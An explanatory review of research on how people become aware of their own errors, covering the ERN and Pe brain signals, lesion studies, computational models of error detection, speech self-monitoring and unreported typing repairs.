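The ERN is usually measured against correct responses, but trials without a target have none. Dumsky and colleagues therefore used correct responses from trials with a visible target, and the result depends on which of those trials are used. They chose the trials with the 133-millisecond target as the closest match. Compared with correct responses to the 250-millisecond target, the reported errors showed a significant negative wave of −0.55 microvolts (p = 0.011), which could be a small ERN.

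The early difference probably isn't a signal that alerted people to their errors, because such a signal should have been larger after errors they recognised than after guesses they were unsure about. The unsure guesses showed almost the same difference from the 250-millisecond trials, at −0.53 microvolts. When reported errors were compared directly with these guesses, without using the 250-millisecond trials, the two waves were nearly identical (p = 0.92).

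Failing to measure an ERN also doesn't show that there was none. The −0.08 figure has a standard error of 0.24, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.4 microvolts. That interval just includes −0.55, the average ERN with the 133-millisecond target, so the data do not rule out an ERN of that size. In a direct comparison, the ERN without a target was clearly smaller than with the 250-millisecond target, but not significantly smaller than with the 133-millisecond one (p = 0.21).

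The claim that the ERN and the Pe come from separate systems depends most on a test of whether the ERN changed across the three conditions in a way that the Pe did not. The test gave p = 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Because the 2018 experiment had already found the same pattern, this looks more like a result of too little data than a failed prediction, but a larger replication would be useful.

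Excluding 12 of the 33 participants is less of a problem than it might seem. It makes sense to study people who noticed their errors when testing whether awareness is possible without an ERN. Selecting them should not make an ERN disappear either, because if the ERN produced awareness, the people who noticed the most errors should have had the largest one. The exclusion does make it hard to say how common this ability is, and the researchers chose the 40% detection cutoff after looking at how the detection rates were distributed.

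The excluded participants noticed errors about as well as the others when the target was visible, and did worse only when it was missing. They also had a smaller Pe in that condition, which suggests that they lacked evidence of their errors and were not just reluctant to report them. Dumsky and colleagues suggest that these people may have relied on knowing the correct response, and therefore on the process behind the ERN. This is a guess based on only 12 people, but if it is right, people differ in how they become aware of the same error.

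The good detectors also became aware of their errors in an unusual way, because they knew which key they had pressed and the instructions had told them that this key was always wrong. The experiment is good evidence that people can become aware of an error by inference, without an ERN. It is weaker evidence about ordinary slips, where the person knows what they should have done and an ERN normally occurs.

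### Patients whose early signal no longer singles out errors

Researchers can study ordinary slips in people whose early signal isn't working properly because of brain damage. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling* compared seven men with damage to the rostral ACC, seven healthy men, and seven men with damage outside the frontal lobes. The men pressed a key to show which way an arrowhead was pointing, while ignoring the arrowheads above and below it. Then they said "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong).

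In the ERN time window, brain signals for errors and correct responses differed by about 10 microvolts in both comparison groups, but by only 1.8 in the patients with rostral ACC damage. These patients judged their own responses about as well as the others did. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 97.7, compared with 99.0 for the healthy men and 97.7 for the other patients. Their Pe was also similar to that of the other groups, which counts against the proposal that the rostral ACC is the main source of the Pe.

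These patients still had an ERN. After errors, their brain wave was about as negative as in the other groups. But the wave after correct responses had become negative too, so the early signal no longer distinguished errors from correct responses. This is still a problem for the idea that awareness depends on the early signal, because someone relying on it would presumably have started calling correct responses wrong, and the patients did not.

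The early signal may matter more for improving accuracy after an error. Men in both comparison groups were 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate immediately after an error, but the patients with rostral ACC damage did not improve. All three groups slowed down after errors, so slowing alone was evidently not enough to improve the patients' accuracy.

Seven patients is a small group, and with scores this close to perfect, a mild loss of awareness would be hard to detect. The errors were also easy to notice, such as pressing "left" for an arrowhead that plainly points right. The patients might have done worse on a task that gave them less evidence of their errors.

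### The insula and the body's reaction

Brain scans suggest that another area may be involved in awareness: the anterior insula, the front part of a region of cortex folded inside each side of the brain. *Error awareness and the insula* describes an antisaccade experiment in which the anterior insula was the only area whose activity differed between noticed and unnoticed errors. In a version of the colour-word task, the right insula and part of the left parietal cortex were more active after noticed errors. Dali and colleagues' much larger study found differences in seventeen areas, so the antisaccade experiment probably missed differences in other areas because its sample was small.

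The insula is a plausible candidate because it receives information about the state of the body, and the body reacts to errors. The heart slows more after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, and O'Connell and colleagues found that people also sweat more after errors they notice. The insula might detect these changes and add them to the evidence that an error occurred. But the heart might also slow because the person has realised their mistake, and the review leaves open whether the bodily reaction is a cause, a result or only a correlate of awareness.

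The same doubt applies to activity in the insula. The insula belongs to a network that responds to all kinds of salient events, and an error becomes salient once a person notices it. Brain scans are too slow to show whether the activity or the awareness came first.

Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, used 128-electrode EEG to try to establish the order and estimate where the activity came from. Fourteen students pressed a key if two faces had the same expression and held back if the expressions differed. As the researchers had predicted, the estimated activity during the Pe was in the insula, but it was in the left posterior part, which is more involved in touch and the sense of movement. Later, part of the right frontal cortex was active after both noticed and unnoticed errors but not after correct responses,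 so late brain activity does not always accompany awareness.

Locating a deep source from the scalp is difficult. In this experiment, noticed errors also came mainly from faces that were easy to tell apart and unnoticed errors from faces that were hard to tell apart, so some of the differences may reflect difficulty rather than awareness.

Patients with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals to and from the cortex, provide more direct evidence of impaired awareness. *Error awareness and the insula* describes patients who signalled only 39% of their errors, compared with 85% for healthy people of a similar age. Some may have noticed errors but avoided the extra button press because they were slow to respond. But the patients also had a smaller Pe, which suggests a real loss of awareness.

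The location of the damage seems to have made a difference. The Pe was missing in patients with damage centred on the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus, and only slightly reduced in patients with damage to the ventral anterior and ventrolateral anterior nuclei. The ERN showed the opposite pattern. This analysis included few patients, but the same result in larger studies would be strong evidence that the two signals have separate pathways, because it would show that damage can remove either signal and leave the other.

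### One route to awareness or several?

In the cascade view, the ERN is an early step toward awareness. It signals that something is wrong and contributes to the evidence that the Pe reflects. In one version, the ERN reflects conflict between the response the person made and the correct one, and people report an error once enough conflict has built up. In the two-system view, separate mechanisms produce the ERN and the Pe, using different information. A fast mechanism produces the ERN by comparing the person's response with the correct one, while a slower mechanism produces the Pe from any available evidence that something has gone wrong.

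The cascade view easily explains why the ERN grows as people become surer they made an error, as in Shalgi and Deouell's betting experiment. Its supporters have to explain how people can report errors when the ERN is missing or no longer distinguishes errors from correct responses, and why the ERN did not change when Steinhauser and Yeung made people more cautious.

Supporters of the two-system view say the ERN and awareness often go together because both depend on how clearly the person has identified the correct response, as in Scheffers and Coles's experiment with faint letters. The ERN would then be larger after noticed errors even if it didn't help people notice them. This explanation works well for faint and hidden stimuli. It is less convincing for the betting experiment, where the objects were clearly visible, although people's attention to them may still have varied.

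The experiments with hidden targets count against any cascade in which awareness *requires* an ERN. The ERN might still contribute to awareness, as Dumsky and colleagues say explicitly. *Error awareness and the insula* takes a position between the two views, close to Wessel's suggestion that the ERN is one of several contributors to awareness. On this view, other evidence could make up for a missing ERN.

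This intermediate position seems to fit the results best, but partly because almost any result is compatible with some mixture of sources. A stricter test would use a task hard enough that people fail to notice many of their errors, and would weaken the ERN without changing anything else they know about their responses. If they then noticed fewer errors than before, the ERN must normally help them notice errors.

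### Does the Pe produce awareness?

A brain signal could match people's reports perfectly without causing their awareness. The Pe might instead be a reaction to that awareness. *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review of research on confidence and error monitoring, mentions evidence that the Pe is a variant of the P3, a positive wave that follows rare or important events. Realising that you have made a mistake is often such an event.

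Under cautious and free reporting, the Pe varied in size across reported errors, so it is unlikely to be an all-or-nothing reaction to awareness. But the reaction may be stronger when people are surer that they were wrong. Cautious participants reported mainly the errors they were surest of, and those may have produced the strongest reactions. A graded Pe is therefore compatible with both explanations.

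Some of the Pe may also come from reporting errors. Dumsky and colleagues cite a finding that the Pe is larger when people have to report their errors than when they don't. Reporting can't explain all of it, because Di Gregorio and colleagues found a Pe in people who never had to report anything.

The Pe begins before people press the error button, so the press cannot be its cause. Murphy and colleagues also found that the Pe is closely tied to the moment of the press. But people may become aware of an error some time before they report it, so the Pe could still come after awareness.

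To test whether the Pe produces awareness, researchers would have to change the process behind it and see whether people noticed more or fewer of their errors. The interventions they have tried are much less precise. For example, *Error awareness and the insula* describes an experiment in which healthy people noticed more of their errors after taking the stimulant methylphenidate than after a placebo. The drug increases the action of dopamine and norepinephrine, which affect attention and arousal as well as error processing, so a change in any of the three could explain the improvement.

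## How can a system find its own mistake without being told?

In most of these experiments, participants found many of their errors even though nobody told them when they had made one. It is not obvious how they did this, because a person who picks the option that seems best has already used the information they have. If they go over it again, the same option should still seem best.

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) use a simple model in which a person judges whether something on a screen is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and +1 for right. The display produces an internal signal, X_act, which averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion but varies from trial to trial because of random noise. The person's response, a, is "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise.

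If both directions are equally common and the noise follows a bell curve with variance σ², Bayes' rule gives the odds that the motion is rightward:

odds for "right" = exp(2 × X_act / σ²)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. A signal of zero gives odds of 1, or a probability of one half, and any positive signal gives higher odds. The person answers "right" only when the signal is positive, so whenever they do, the probability that "right" is correct is above one half. The same reasoning applies to "left". Their confidence, z, is the probability that their response was correct. Its lowest value is 0.5, which occurs when X_act is zero.

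Fleming and Daw call this a first-order model, because the same signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. A first-order system can be unsure of its answer, but when there are two options, it can never calculate that the answer is more likely wrong than right. With three options, the best might have a probability of only 0.4, but it would still be at least as probable as either alternative. People do conclude that they were wrong, often within a second, so they must evaluate the choice using something they did not use to make it. Theories of error detection differ over what that is.

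### Comparing the response with the intended one

According to the most common theory of the ERN, the brain compares the response it has just made with the correct one and signals an error if they differ. It gets the information about its own response from an efference copy, an internal copy of the command it sent to the muscles.

The usual explanation for how people notice their own errors is that, when hurrying, they respond before they have finished processing the stimulus. They keep processing it after the response, and once they work out the correct answer, they can tell that their response was wrong. This would explain how someone can make an error and still detect it, even though detecting it seems to require knowing the correct response.

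Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, object that the ERN begins too early to come from this comparison. In their simulations, and in another group's recordings of people preparing to move, the wrong response was still more active than the right one when the ERN began. At that moment the brain's best estimate of the correct response would still be the wrong one, so comparing it with what the hand did would show no difference. The comparison theory could avoid this objection if the brain did not need to settle on a correct response before making the comparison, but the theory would then be very similar to the one Yeung and colleagues propose instead.

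### Conflict after the response

Yeung and colleagues argue that the brain can detect errors without comparing its response with anything. They simulated a task in which people press one key for a central H and another for a central S, while ignoring the letters on either side. Their network has one unit for each response, and the two units inhibit each other. The network responds when either unit's activation reaches a threshold. A further unit measures conflict, which is high when both response units are active at once:

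conflict = (activation of H response) × (activation of S response) × (strength of inhibition)

Activation below zero counts as zero, so there is no conflict if either unit is inactive. After a correct response, further processing of the central letter strengthens the response already made and suppresses the other one, so conflict soon disappears. After an error, further processing activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active, so the two conflict. With activations of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, conflict is 0.3 times the strength of inhibition. In the simulation, the difference in conflict between errors and correct responses peaked 80 milliseconds after the response, at about the same time as the ERN.

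This kind of conflict could reveal an error even though nothing in the network represents which response was correct. Yeung and colleagues tested a detector that signalled an error whenever conflict after the response passed a threshold. With the simulation set to favour accuracy over speed, the detector caught 75% of errors at one threshold and gave false alarms on 4.5% of correct responses. Because correct responses were ten times as common as errors, more than a third of its alarms would be false. In 1,000 trials, it would flag 68 of the 90 errors and 41 of the 910 correct responses.

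The false alarms arose because some conflict also lingers just after correct responses. When the detector waited briefly before measuring conflict, it caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its alarms were false. People in similar experiments caught 80–95% of their errors, and 7–9% of their error signals were false alarms. Conflict therefore contains enough information to explain how well people detect errors in simple tasks, though Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove people use it.

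On this theory, the ERN reflects conflict that the brain may then use to detect an error, so an ERN does not show that the brain has already detected one. Yeung and colleagues point out that this fits the antisaccade experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues. People in that experiment nearly always corrected the wrong glances they had not noticed, so those errors should have produced plenty of conflict, and they did produce an ERN.

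The conflict theory is less able to explain the small negative wave that follows correct responses. The review *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* notes that conflict on correct trials should peak before the response, but this wave comes after it. Conflict also can't explain how people noticed their errors when a meaningless pattern replaced the target letter, because nothing on the screen could then activate the correct response. Those errors had no measurable ERN, as the theory predicts, but people must have noticed them in some other way.

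### An outcome worse than expected

In *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, Holroyd and Coles (2002) propose a different explanation, based on learning, in which the ERN occurs when the brain first finds that events are going worse than expected.

Holroyd and Coles based their theory on recordings from dopamine cells in monkeys. When a monkey is learning to press a lever at a signal, these cells respond to the reward. Once it has learned the task, they respond to the signal instead, because the signal now predicts the reward. If the reward then fails to arrive, the cells fire less at the moment when it was due. Their activity seems to reflect prediction error, the difference between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go. Holroyd and Coles suggest that after a wrong response, a drop in dopamine reaches the anterior cingulate cortex, where it produces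 the error-related negativity (ERN) and helps the brain learn to respond better.

Suppose a person expects to be right on 90% of trials and earns one point for each correct response. Before responding, they expect 0.9 points. If they press the wrong key, and their brain has learned that this key usually earns nothing for this stimulus, the expected score falls to perhaps 0.1. This drop is a prediction error of −0.8, and it occurs before anyone tells them the result.

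The best evidence for this theory comes from people who did not know they had made an error until they were told. Participants pressed a button when they thought one second had passed, and later saw whether their estimate was close enough. When it was not, the feedback produced a negative wave like the ERN, apparently from the same part of the brain. Yeung and colleagues accept that conflict cannot explain this, since the participants were not choosing between responses when they saw the result. However, they point out that prediction error does not explain why the anterior cingulate is also active when people overcome a competing response and respond correctly.

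The original theory did not fully explain how people find their own errors. The brain can lower its expectations only if something indicates that the response was bad, and Holroyd and Coles gave their model this information when they simulated the letter task. Holroyd and colleagues (2005) later added a monitor that recognises states associated with bad outcomes, such as a particular letter combined with a particular key. This combination does not exist until the person presses the key, which would explain why the brain can recognise it as bad and still fail to prevent it.

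The two theories may be compatible. Yeung and colleagues suggest that the brain could detect an error from conflict and then use a prediction error to learn from it.

### Evidence that keeps arriving

Comparison and conflict both require the brain to keep processing the stimulus after the response. The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt and his colleagues had already proposed this as the basis of error correction. They compared choosing a response to a committee that announces its decision before all the votes are in, so that later votes may show the decision was wrong.

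If this is right, people should correct more of their errors when the stimulus stays visible for longer, as Rabbitt and Vyas found in 1981. Interrupting the processing should also make errors harder to detect. In a later experiment by Rabbitt, young adults reported 79% of their errors when they had a second before the next stimulus. They reported 56% when the new stimulus appeared only 150 milliseconds after an error, although they had been told to ignore that stimulus. Lost evidence may not explain the whole drop, because the new stimulus could also have distracted people from reporting errors they had noticed.

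Fleming and Daw describe a simple version of this idea, the postdecisional model. Confidence comes from a second signal, X_conf, which is the original signal plus whatever arrives later:

X_conf = X_act + X_new

Suppose each signal has a variance of 1 and X_act is +0.3 when the person responds. The odds for "right" are exp(0.6), or about 1.8, so "right" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.65. Information that was still being processed then adds a reading of −1.2, which brings the total to −0.9 and lowers the odds for "right" to exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. The probability that the response was correct is now only 0.14, even though it was the better choice when the person made it. Much of the data on the Pe fits this account, in which evidence continues to build up after a response.

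This model assumes that all the earlier evidence is still available when the person evaluates the choice. In a real brain, that evidence may have faded, or the part that judges the choice may receive only a noisy copy of it.

### Judging yourself as you would judge someone else

Fleming and Daw's main proposal is a second-order model, in which confidence comes from a signal partly separate from the one behind the choice. They introduce it with two imaginary people. An actor watches the display and says "right". A judge, who has also seen the display but doesn't know exactly what the actor saw, must decide whether the actor was correct. The judge should use their own view of the display but also count the actor's answer as evidence, since the actor is usually correct. Fleming and Daw suggest that people evaluate their own choices in the same way.

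In this model, the signal X_act determines the choice, and the signal X_conf is used to evaluate it. The two signals have noise levels σ_act and σ_conf, and ρ is their correlation for a given true direction. When ρ is high, whatever distorts one signal tends to distort the other in the same way.

Suppose both signals average −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion, each with a variance of 1 and independent noise (ρ = 0). The system has chosen "right", but the evaluating signal is −1.5. How likely is the choice to be correct?

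The choice itself favours "right". With these settings, X_act is above zero on 84.1% of rightward trials and 15.9% of leftward ones, so the system is 5.30 times as likely to choose "right" when the motion really is rightward. The evaluating signal favours "left", because a reading of −1.5 is only exp(−3), or 0.050, times as likely with rightward motion as with leftward motion. Because the noise is independent, the two ratios can be multiplied:

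odds for "right" = 5.30 × 0.050 = 0.26

probability that "right" is correct = 0.26 / 1.26 = 0.21

The system therefore estimates a 0.79 probability that its choice was wrong. It needs no feedback to do this because the evaluating signal contains information that the system did not use to make the choice.

If the evaluating signal had been −0.5, it would still have pointed left, but more weakly. The odds for "right" would have been 5.30 × 0.37, or about 1.9, and the system would have calculated a 0.66 probability that its choice was correct. With these settings, only a reading below about −0.83 would outweigh the choice. The system would detect 57% of its errors and wrongly flag 3% of its correct choices. It would miss the other 43% of errors even though it used all the information in the evaluating signal and the choice correctly, so an undetected error doesn't necessarily mean that a monitoring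 system has failed.

Detection also depends on what the system believes about itself. If it wrongly believed its choices were correct 97% of the time, it would give its choice a weight of about 32 instead of 5.30. A reading of −1.5 would then leave it 62% confident in the same wrong answer. Fleming and Daw use mistaken beliefs of this kind to explain why people can be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

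Error detection improves as the evaluating signal becomes less noisy. It becomes harder when that signal shares most of its noise with the signal behind the choice, because the noise that caused a wrong choice also distorts the evaluation. If the noise is perfectly correlated (ρ = 1) and both signals are equally noisy, they are identical. The model is then first-order, and confidence cannot fall below one half.

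The second-order model predicts that making a choice affects confidence, because the choice is itself evidence. People who rate their confidence after choosing should therefore distinguish right from wrong answers better than people who rate it beforehand, and should be less confident overall. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, which Fleming and Daw discuss, participants decided whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding distinguished right from wrong answers better. They were also less confident on average, but this difference was not significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people judged their choices more accurately when they had information about their own actions, but their confidence fell in only one of the two.

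The prediction about accuracy therefore has more support than the one about overall confidence. But people who rate their confidence after choosing may also have had more time to process the evidence, and the postdecisional model could explain an improvement that came from that extra time.

The second-order model is very flexible. With some settings it behaves as if confidence came from a noisy copy of the signal behind the choice, and with others as if the brain processed two signals in parallel. This flexibility makes the model useful for comparing theories, including for language models, but also hard to refute with a single result. Researchers have begun to test it on language models.

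### Catching a slip of the tongue

Speech is a harder case than pressing one of two keys, because a speaker chooses a word from thousands and must then pronounce it. Researchers agree that speakers catch some errors by hearing themselves. Speakers also seem to catch errors internally. Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, notes that they sometimes stop within 100 to 150 milliseconds of an error, which is too soon to have heard it. They can also detect errors when loud noise masks their voice. In one experiment that tricked people into swapping the first sounds of two words, people made fewer slips when the result would have been obscene, but their skin conductance rose more in those cases, so they seem to have caught the obscene slips before saying them.

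Researchers disagree about how speakers catch errors internally. Roelofs argues that speakers use the same system they use to understand other people. The brain sends the planned word to this comprehension system before the speaker says it, then compares what the system recognises with what the speaker meant. If someone means a cat but has planned the word "dog", the system recognises "dog", which does not match the idea of a cat.

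Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, argues that speakers detect such errors from conflict inside the system that produces speech. If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally active, an error is likely, whichever word is correct. Nozari compares this to a smoke detector, which can warn of a fire without knowing what a fire is. Detecting errors by comparison requires a separate record of the correct answer. The brain may have one for speech sounds, since the movements that produce a sound are distinct from the way it sounds. Nozari knows of no evidence that the brain stores words twice.

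This objection is weaker against Roelofs's theory than it first appears, because the theory proposes a comparison between a recognised word and an intended meaning, which does not obviously require two stores of words.

Some of the main evidence comes from people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. They sometimes reject a word they have just said without being able to replace it. In one study they did this for 38% of meaning errors, such as "dog" for "cat", but only 8% of sound errors. Nozari takes these rejections as evidence that people can detect an error without knowing the correct answer, as the conflict theory predicts. But Roelofs's theory can explain them too, because someone who wants to name a cat can tell that "dog" doesn't match the meaning they intended, even if they can't find the word "cat".

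Nozari's other evidence from aphasia is harder to explain this way. In a study of 29 people, the share of their errors of meaning that they caught depended on the estimated strength of their connections between meanings and words, not on how well they understood speech. Roelofs replies that they may have caught the errors by hearing themselves, and that self-monitoring could differ from ordinary comprehension because it also requires a comparison. Another study, of 48 stroke survivors, did find that those with better comprehension monitored themselves better.

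Roelofs also questions whether the brain monitors conflict. Burle and colleagues measured muscle activity in both hands and found that the ERN was smaller when conflict was greater, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Nozari objects that their measure multiplies the two activations, so it gives 0.09 both for 0.3 and 0.3 and for 0.1 and 0.9, although only the first pair is closely matched. Nozari's own model uses the difference between the two most active words. This defence is reasonable, but Yeung and colleagues also multiplied activations, so the evidence for their version of the theory does not automatically support Nozari's.

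Nozari concludes that speakers probably need several kinds of monitor, since choosing a word and controlling the tongue are such different tasks. Roelofs prefers a single mechanism because it is simpler and can check every aspect of speech. The evidence from aphasia does not show which view is right, partly because the patients had usually spoken before they rejected a word, so they could have heard themselves. Researchers could mask the patients' voices with noise, but Nozari notes that people still hear themselves through their skull bones, and that noise changes how they speak.

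### Does detecting an error require consciousness?

According to one theory, people monitor their own speech through the comprehension system, but researchers disagree about whether this requires conscious checking. Willem Levelt, who developed the theory, wrote that people hardly ever correct themselves "without a touch of awareness". Nozari treats conscious, deliberate checking as a defining feature of the theory, and argues that Roelofs's largely automatic version belongs to a different class. Roelofs replied in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) that the theory requires only that speakers use the comprehension system. If Roelofs is right, a brain could compare a word with its intended meaning whether or not the speaker was conscious of the result.

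Conflict neither requires nor rules out awareness of an error. Nozari argues that the brain can use conflict to detect errors unconsciously, but that the process behind the ERN may then trigger awareness. A prediction error could likewise change what a person does next time without their knowing that anything went wrong.

Second-order evaluation alone cannot show that a system is conscious of its error, although it seems more like awareness because the system assesses its own choice and can conclude that it was wrong. Fleming and Daw's model uses the same calculation for a system's own choice and for someone else's, and a spreadsheet can do the arithmetic in the worked example and get 0.21.

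## Can people correct a mistake without noticing it?

People often correct mistaken eye movements without reporting the mistake, as the students did in Nieuwenhuis and colleagues' experiment. Kirschner and colleagues describe this as common in antisaccade tasks, where people have to look away from a sudden flash.

The brain may correct an eye movement without detecting the error, because it may already be preparing the correct movement when it makes the wrong one. People also move their eyes constantly without thinking about it, so eye movements may be a poor guide to more complicated actions.

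Typing errors take more work to repair. The typist has to stop, press backspace, type the right letter and carry on from the right place in the word. Backspace isn't part of any word, so pressing it can't be explained as a correct keystroke that arrived late. Stafford (2014) describes pressing backspace as a highly practised way of signalling an error. The psychologist Gordon Logan argues that skilled typing is largely automatic, but that typists need conscious control to repair an error. Pinet and Nozari tested whether repair does require conscious control.

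### Pressing backspace without reporting it

Pinet and Nozari tested 60 people in their first study and 85 in their second, with eight taking part in both. Participants typed about 75 words a minute on average. On each trial, they heard an uncommon word of seven or eight letters and had 1.8 seconds to type it, with the letters appearing on the screen as usual. They then reported whether they had made an error. Pinet and Nozari stressed in the instructions that corrected errors still counted. They treated any use of backspace as an attempted repair, whether or not the word came out right.

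In the first study, people attempted 900 repairs and said after 173 of them (19%) that they had made no error. Some people might have pressed the wrong answer key or misunderstood the question, so in the second study they had to type "yes" or "no", and the question became "Did you make an error when you first typed the word?" If they said yes, the computer asked whether they had tried to correct the error. It also asked this if they said no but had pressed backspace, which gave them another chance to report the repair.

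After these changes, people said "no error" after 394 of 3,817 attempted repairs, or about 10%. Most participants (82%) did this at least once. When the computer then asked directly about a correction, they admitted to 153 of the 394 and denied the other 241. The people who changed their answer could evidently recall the repair when asked, so the 241 denials, about 6% of all attempted repairs in the second study, are better evidence of unaware repair.

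Some of those denials may be careless answers. When people had admitted an error and pressed backspace, they still denied trying to correct it on 7% of trials. They also claimed to have tried to correct an error on 825 trials where they had not pressed backspace, though some may have meant to and run out of time. Carelessness at a rate of 7% would not explain why people denied 61% of the repairs after first saying "no error", but admitting to a correction would have meant contradicting that first answer.

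Pinet and Nozari point out that their argument does not depend on how common unaware repairs are, because a single genuine case would show that people can repair a typing error without consciously deciding to. They are right, but they still need to be confident that at least some of the cases are genuine, and occasional wrong answers from participants are hard to rule out completely. The best reason for confidence is that the unreported repairs differed from the reported ones in ways that random wrong answers would not explain.

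### How the unreported repairs differed

In this analysis, 2,023 of the 3,858 attempted repairs, about half, ended with the right word. People failed to report 23% of the successful attempts, compared with 11% of the unsuccessful ones. (These percentages are probably averages across participants, because they are too high to be shares of all attempts pooled.) The unreported repairs therefore included real corrections, not just aimless backspacing.

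They were also slightly faster. Pinet and Nozari compared the timing of repairs in which people pressed backspace immediately after the wrong letter:

| Average time since the previous key (milliseconds) | Reported repairs | Unreported repairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Letters before the error | 173 | 167 |
| Wrong letter | 238 | 227 |
| Backspace | 395 | 385 |
| Replacement letter | 182 | 164 |
| Letters after the repair | 84 | 77 |

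Only the differences for the backspace and the replacement letter were statistically significant. Pinet and Nozari conclude that awareness is related to the repair itself, not to how the error arose or how the typist continued afterwards.

They explain both results with a model in which detecting an error makes the typist automatically press backspace and replace the wrong letter with the next most active one. At the same time, the brain begins to engage attention, which can slow the repair down and check it. If only one other letter is active, it is usually the right one, so the repair is quick and successful and may be over before attention is engaged. If several letters are active, choosing between them takes longer, so attention is more likely to be engaged before the repair is over, and the chosen letter is more likely to be wrong.

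The timing only modestly supports this model. In unreported repairs, the backspace came on average just 10 milliseconds earlier than in reported ones, while individual times varied by more than 100 milliseconds. On average, it came 385 milliseconds after the wrong letter, well into the period when the Pe normally occurs. Most unreported repairs were therefore slow enough that awareness would have had time to develop.

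People seem to have left repairs of more than one kind of error unreported. They failed to report 23% of repairs when they had hit a key next to the right one, an error that usually comes from a badly aimed finger. They failed to report 18% when the wrong key was further away, which usually comes from choosing the wrong letter before the finger starts to move. The difference between the two rates was not significant.

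Pinet and Nozari also considered whether typists had memorised some errors together with their repairs, as someone who often types "teh" might learn the mistake and its correction as a single habit. But the 46 words with only unreported repairs were all at least seven letters long and generally not among the more common words, and different people made errors at different places in them.

### Were the repairs noticed and then forgotten?

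The computer displayed the question only after the typing period had ended, so a typist could have noticed the error, repaired it and forgotten about it by then.

Pinet and Nozari tested whether typists had simply forgotten the repairs they didn't report. People remember the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle, so forgetting should have left the most repairs unreported in the middle of words. The share of unreported repairs was actually highest at the first and last letters. The average position was almost the same for reported and unreported repairs, at 5.49 and 5.47 letters from the end of the word (p = 0.30). They conclude that forgetting does not explain the missing reports.

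The result for the last letter is the strongest part of this argument, because those repairs were the most recent. If people simply forgot repairs over time, they should have reported these most often.

But people could also forget a repair because the finished word looks right. A typist may notice a wrong letter, replace it, see a correctly spelled word and then answer "no". The position of the letter would make little difference. This would also explain why people were less likely to report successful repairs. Pinet and Nozari find this explanation less convincing, because the typists could see the wrong letter on the screen before they deleted it. The finished word would have to make them forget what they had just seen. That seems possible if they saw the letter only briefly and had no reason to remember it.

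The position test therefore counts against ordinary forgetting, but it doesn't rule out that the typist was briefly aware of the error and forgot it on seeing the correct word. A better test would be to blank the screen on a small share of trials, as soon as the typist pressed backspace, and immediately ask what had happened. If typists still denied making an error, forgetting would be much less plausible.

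### Taking the blame for the computer's errors

In *Cognitive illusions of authorship reveal hierarchical error detection in skilled typists*, Logan and Crump (2010) separated what typists did from what they saw. As people typed single words, the computer secretly corrected some of their errors and added errors they had not made.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist tended to report | Typing speed afterwards |
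|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | Right word | No error | No slowing |
| Wrong letter | Wrong letter | Error | Slower |
| Wrong letter | Right word | No error | Slower |
| Right word | Wrong letter | Error | No slowing |

The typists took credit for the computer's corrections and blame for its errors, but their typing speed depended on what they had actually typed. Logan and Crump conclude that typists detect errors both by looking at the screen and by monitoring their keystrokes, and that their reports depend mostly on the screen.

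The corrected errors are a clear case of implicit error detection. The inserted errors show that people can also sincerely report an error they never made.

Typists might still have felt a finger go wrong but trusted the screen, since computers rarely correct typing in secret. In a third experiment, Logan and Crump warned typists that the computer might insert or correct errors. The typists became fairly good at recognising inserted errors, but they still tended to take credit for words the computer had corrected. If they had clearly felt themselves hit the wrong key, the warning should have helped them identify the corrected errors too. This makes it less likely that they had noticed the errors and deferred to the screen, although a faint feeling of having slipped might not have changed their answers.

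These results also make it harder to interpret the unreported repairs in Pinet and Nozari's study. If typists judge their work mainly by what is on the screen, a successful repair removes the evidence they would normally use to report an error. They could then fail to report the error whether they never noticed it or noticed it only briefly.

### Slowing down after an error

Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after errors they did not report, but people in other experiments slowed down only after errors they did report. There are two main explanations for slowing after an error. People may become more careful, in which case their next response should also be more accurate. Or the error may distract them because it is unusual, which would make their next response slower but no more accurate. Fievez, Derosiere and colleagues argue in *Post-error slowing reflects the joint impact of adaptive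 and maladaptive processes* that both contribute.

Kirschner and colleagues tested whether being aware of an error affects how people respond afterwards. They analysed results from 63 of 70 participants, who judged whether numbers were above or below 55 while watching for exceptions. The participants made errors on about 13% of trials and reported 58% of them. After a reported error, their next response was 11.5 milliseconds slower than after a correct one. They did not slow down reliably after unreported errors.

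Despite this slowing, accuracy did not reliably improve after either kind of error once the analysis accounted for the difficulty of the numbers and other differences between trials. Before that adjustment, accuracy appeared to rise by about 3 percentage points after reported errors and 5 after unreported ones. But most errors occurred on the exceptional numbers, and the next number was usually an ordinary one, which was easier.

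Noticing an error did not seem to make people concentrate better either. The numbers appeared in large or small type, and participants were supposed to ignore the type size. A high number in small type, or a low one in large type, tended to slow them down slightly. Better concentration should have reduced this effect, but it increased after reported errors. Kirschner and colleagues find the result difficult to interpret because type size had little effect overall.

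The difference in slowing between reported and unreported errors is also uncertain. Kirschner and colleagues found slowing after reported errors and no reliable slowing after unreported ones, but they found no significant difference when they compared the two directly. The slowing after unreported errors might have been absent, or somewhat smaller and therefore harder to detect.

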